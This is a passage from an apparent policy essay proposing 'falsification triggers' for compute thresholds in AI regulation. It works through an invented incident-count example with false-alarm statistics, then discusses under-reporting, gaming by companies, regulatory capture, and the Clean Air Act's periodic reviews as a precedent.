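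Flood planners have an easier job than AI legislators, because they know the danger is water and need to find out only how much and when. But legislators could still copy their practice of choosing a replacement early. A statute could begin with a compute threshold and include a second trigger, based on capability tests or company size, for use if the first fails. Legislators would then settle the hardest argument, over what the replacement should be, before anyone knew which companies would lose from it.

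### A worked example of a trigger

To be usable, a falsification trigger needs five parts. The following regime is invented, and so are its numbers:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | At most 10% of serious incidents involve models trained below the compute threshold |
| Indicator | The number of such incidents in each batch of 20 confirmed serious incidents |
| Level | 5 or more out of 20 |
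| Measurer | An incident office independent of the regulator and the companies |
| Consequence | Within six months, the regulator must propose a new trigger or publish its reasons for keeping the old one |

If the assumption is true, a batch should contain about two incidents with models below the threshold. It may contain three or four by chance, so the level has to be higher than that. If p is the true share and the incidents are independent, the chance of reaching the level is

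P(5 or more) = 1 − Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 4

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k incidents out of 20. With p = 0.1 this comes to about 4%, which is the rate of false alarms. With p = 0.4 it is about 95%. Other levels would give a different balance:

| Level | Review if the true share is 10% (false alarm) | Review if it is 20% | Review if it is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
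| 3 or more | 32% | 79% | over 99% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 59% | 98% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 37% | 95% |
| 6 or more | 1% | 20% | 87% |

The trigger is good at detecting a badly wrong theory but often misses a moderately wrong one. If the true share is 20%, twice what the regime assumes, a single batch will fail to set off the trigger nearly two times out of three. A batch of 50 with a trigger level of 10 would catch a 20% share 56% of the time, with about 2% false alarms, but the office would have to wait for 50 serious incidents.

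The incidents in a batch also need to be independent. If one popular small model causes five similar accidents in a month, a single fault will bring the batch to the trigger level. The office could avoid this by counting related incidents once.

Under-reporting does more damage. A regime with a compute threshold usually requires reports only about models above it, so the office would hear about the others from victims, doctors or journalists. Suppose that the true share is 40%, and that the office learns of every incident above the threshold but only some of those below it:

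| Incidents below the threshold that the office learns about | Their share of the office's records | Chance that a batch triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 95% |
| Half | 25% | 59% |
| A quarter | 14% | 15% |
| One in six | 10% | 4% |

In the last row, the records look exactly as they would if the theory were true, so the false theory is no more likely to be reviewed than a correct one.

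The office can estimate how many incidents it misses by comparing two independent lists, a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the office has recorded 30 incidents below the threshold, journalists have recorded 20, and 6 appear on both lists. The office found 6 of the journalists' 20, or 30%, so its 30 incidents are probably about 30% of the total, which would be 100. If both lists tend to include the same conspicuous cases, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Even so, a regulator that publishes the estimate admits that its records are incomplete.

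Incident counts are also the wrong indicator for a theory about catastrophes that have not happened yet. Fifty small frauds committed with small models would not refute the fear that one very large model will escape human control. Legislators could use test results instead. California's SB 53 assumes that frontier models need more than 10^26 operations to train, so a suitable trigger might be a model trained with less compute that sets a new record on an agreed set of capability tests. Jared Kaplan has said that some Claude models advanced the frontier with less compute than that, which suggests that this trigger would already have led to a review in 2026.

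### Gaming the numbers and capturing the officials

Companies would have reasons to distort the count. A developer that likes the existing rules could keep quiet about accidents with its smaller models, and one that dislikes the threshold could report every minor fault in them. Training compute is hard to check because the regimes that use it rely on companies' own figures, as Ansari found. The incident office might count a model as below the threshold if its developer refuses to disclose the compute. That would stop companies from protecting the theory by withholding figures, but it would give the threshold's opponents a reason to withhold theirs. Random audits of company records would be better than any such rule, and the office would need legal powers to conduct them.

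Capture is the danger that the officials who update a rule come to serve those who must follow it. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a statement in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, calls the EU's existing threshold too blunt and asks for it to rise to 10^26. The request may be justified, since experts who aren't lobbying for companies also want the number revised. But governments and companies that want less regulation have been much more active on this question than people who might be hurt by a model that falls just below the new threshold.

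Delegated updating is more exposed to pressure from companies than a falsification trigger is, because officials can choose the timing and the evidence. The EU's simplification law, for example, gave the Commission a new power that can only reduce companies' duties. By August 2027 it must specify where companies can skip certain duties for high-risk AI because equivalent product safety rules already apply. The law forbids it to lower the overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council could object, but they would have to notice the problem within months. With a trigger, legislators set the threshold before anyone knows whom it will help, and a separate office determines whether it has been met. A company could still try to influence the review that follows.

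### Constant revision and reviews that nobody acts on

Businesses reasonably want to know what the rules will be in two years, which is a reason to limit false alarms. A trigger with a 4% false alarm rate per batch has about a 36% chance of at least one false alarm over ten batches. If a review begins only after two batches in a row reach the trigger level, that chance falls below 2%, and a true share of 40% would still cause a review after the first two batches about 90% of the time. However, the office would have to wait for 40 incidents instead of 20.

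A false alarm also does limited harm, because the trigger forces a review, not a change of rules. Officials who find that the theory still holds can say so and leave the rules alone. Frequent changes to a numerical limit, like those to the American limit on supercomputers, may well be worse for companies.

The most serious objection to falsification triggers is that governments can ignore the reviews they prompt. British officials ignored the actions from Exercise Alice, and in Europe the Commission's only firm duty after its yearly review is to submit the findings. A trigger therefore needs a consequence that takes effect if nobody responds. The whole rule could expire, as is common in American law, but that would reward opponents who can delay the review. It would be safer to extend a duty that is easy to meet. For example, if the regulator misses its six-month deadline, developers of smaller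 models might have to report serious incidents until it responds. This would give those developers a reason to press for the review and would improve the incident data.

American air pollution law shows that a scheduled review can change what a regime measures. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, with advice from independent scientists. In 1971 the agency set a limit on the total weight of particles in the air. In 1987 it switched to particles of ten micrometres or less, which reach deeper into the lungs, and in 1997 it added a separate limit for those of 2.5 micrometres or less, after studies had linked fine particles to early deaths. The agency kept its founding theory that particles in the air harm health, but replaced a poor proxy with better ones.

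The EPA often missed the five-year deadline for reviewing its air quality standards. Its 1997 decision on particulate matter came after the American Lung Association sued and a court ordered the agency to finish its review. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue when the agency fails to perform a required duty. Legislators who write a falsification trigger for AI would have to decide who can sue over a missed review, since people hurt by a danger that the regime overlooks may not know that a review was due.
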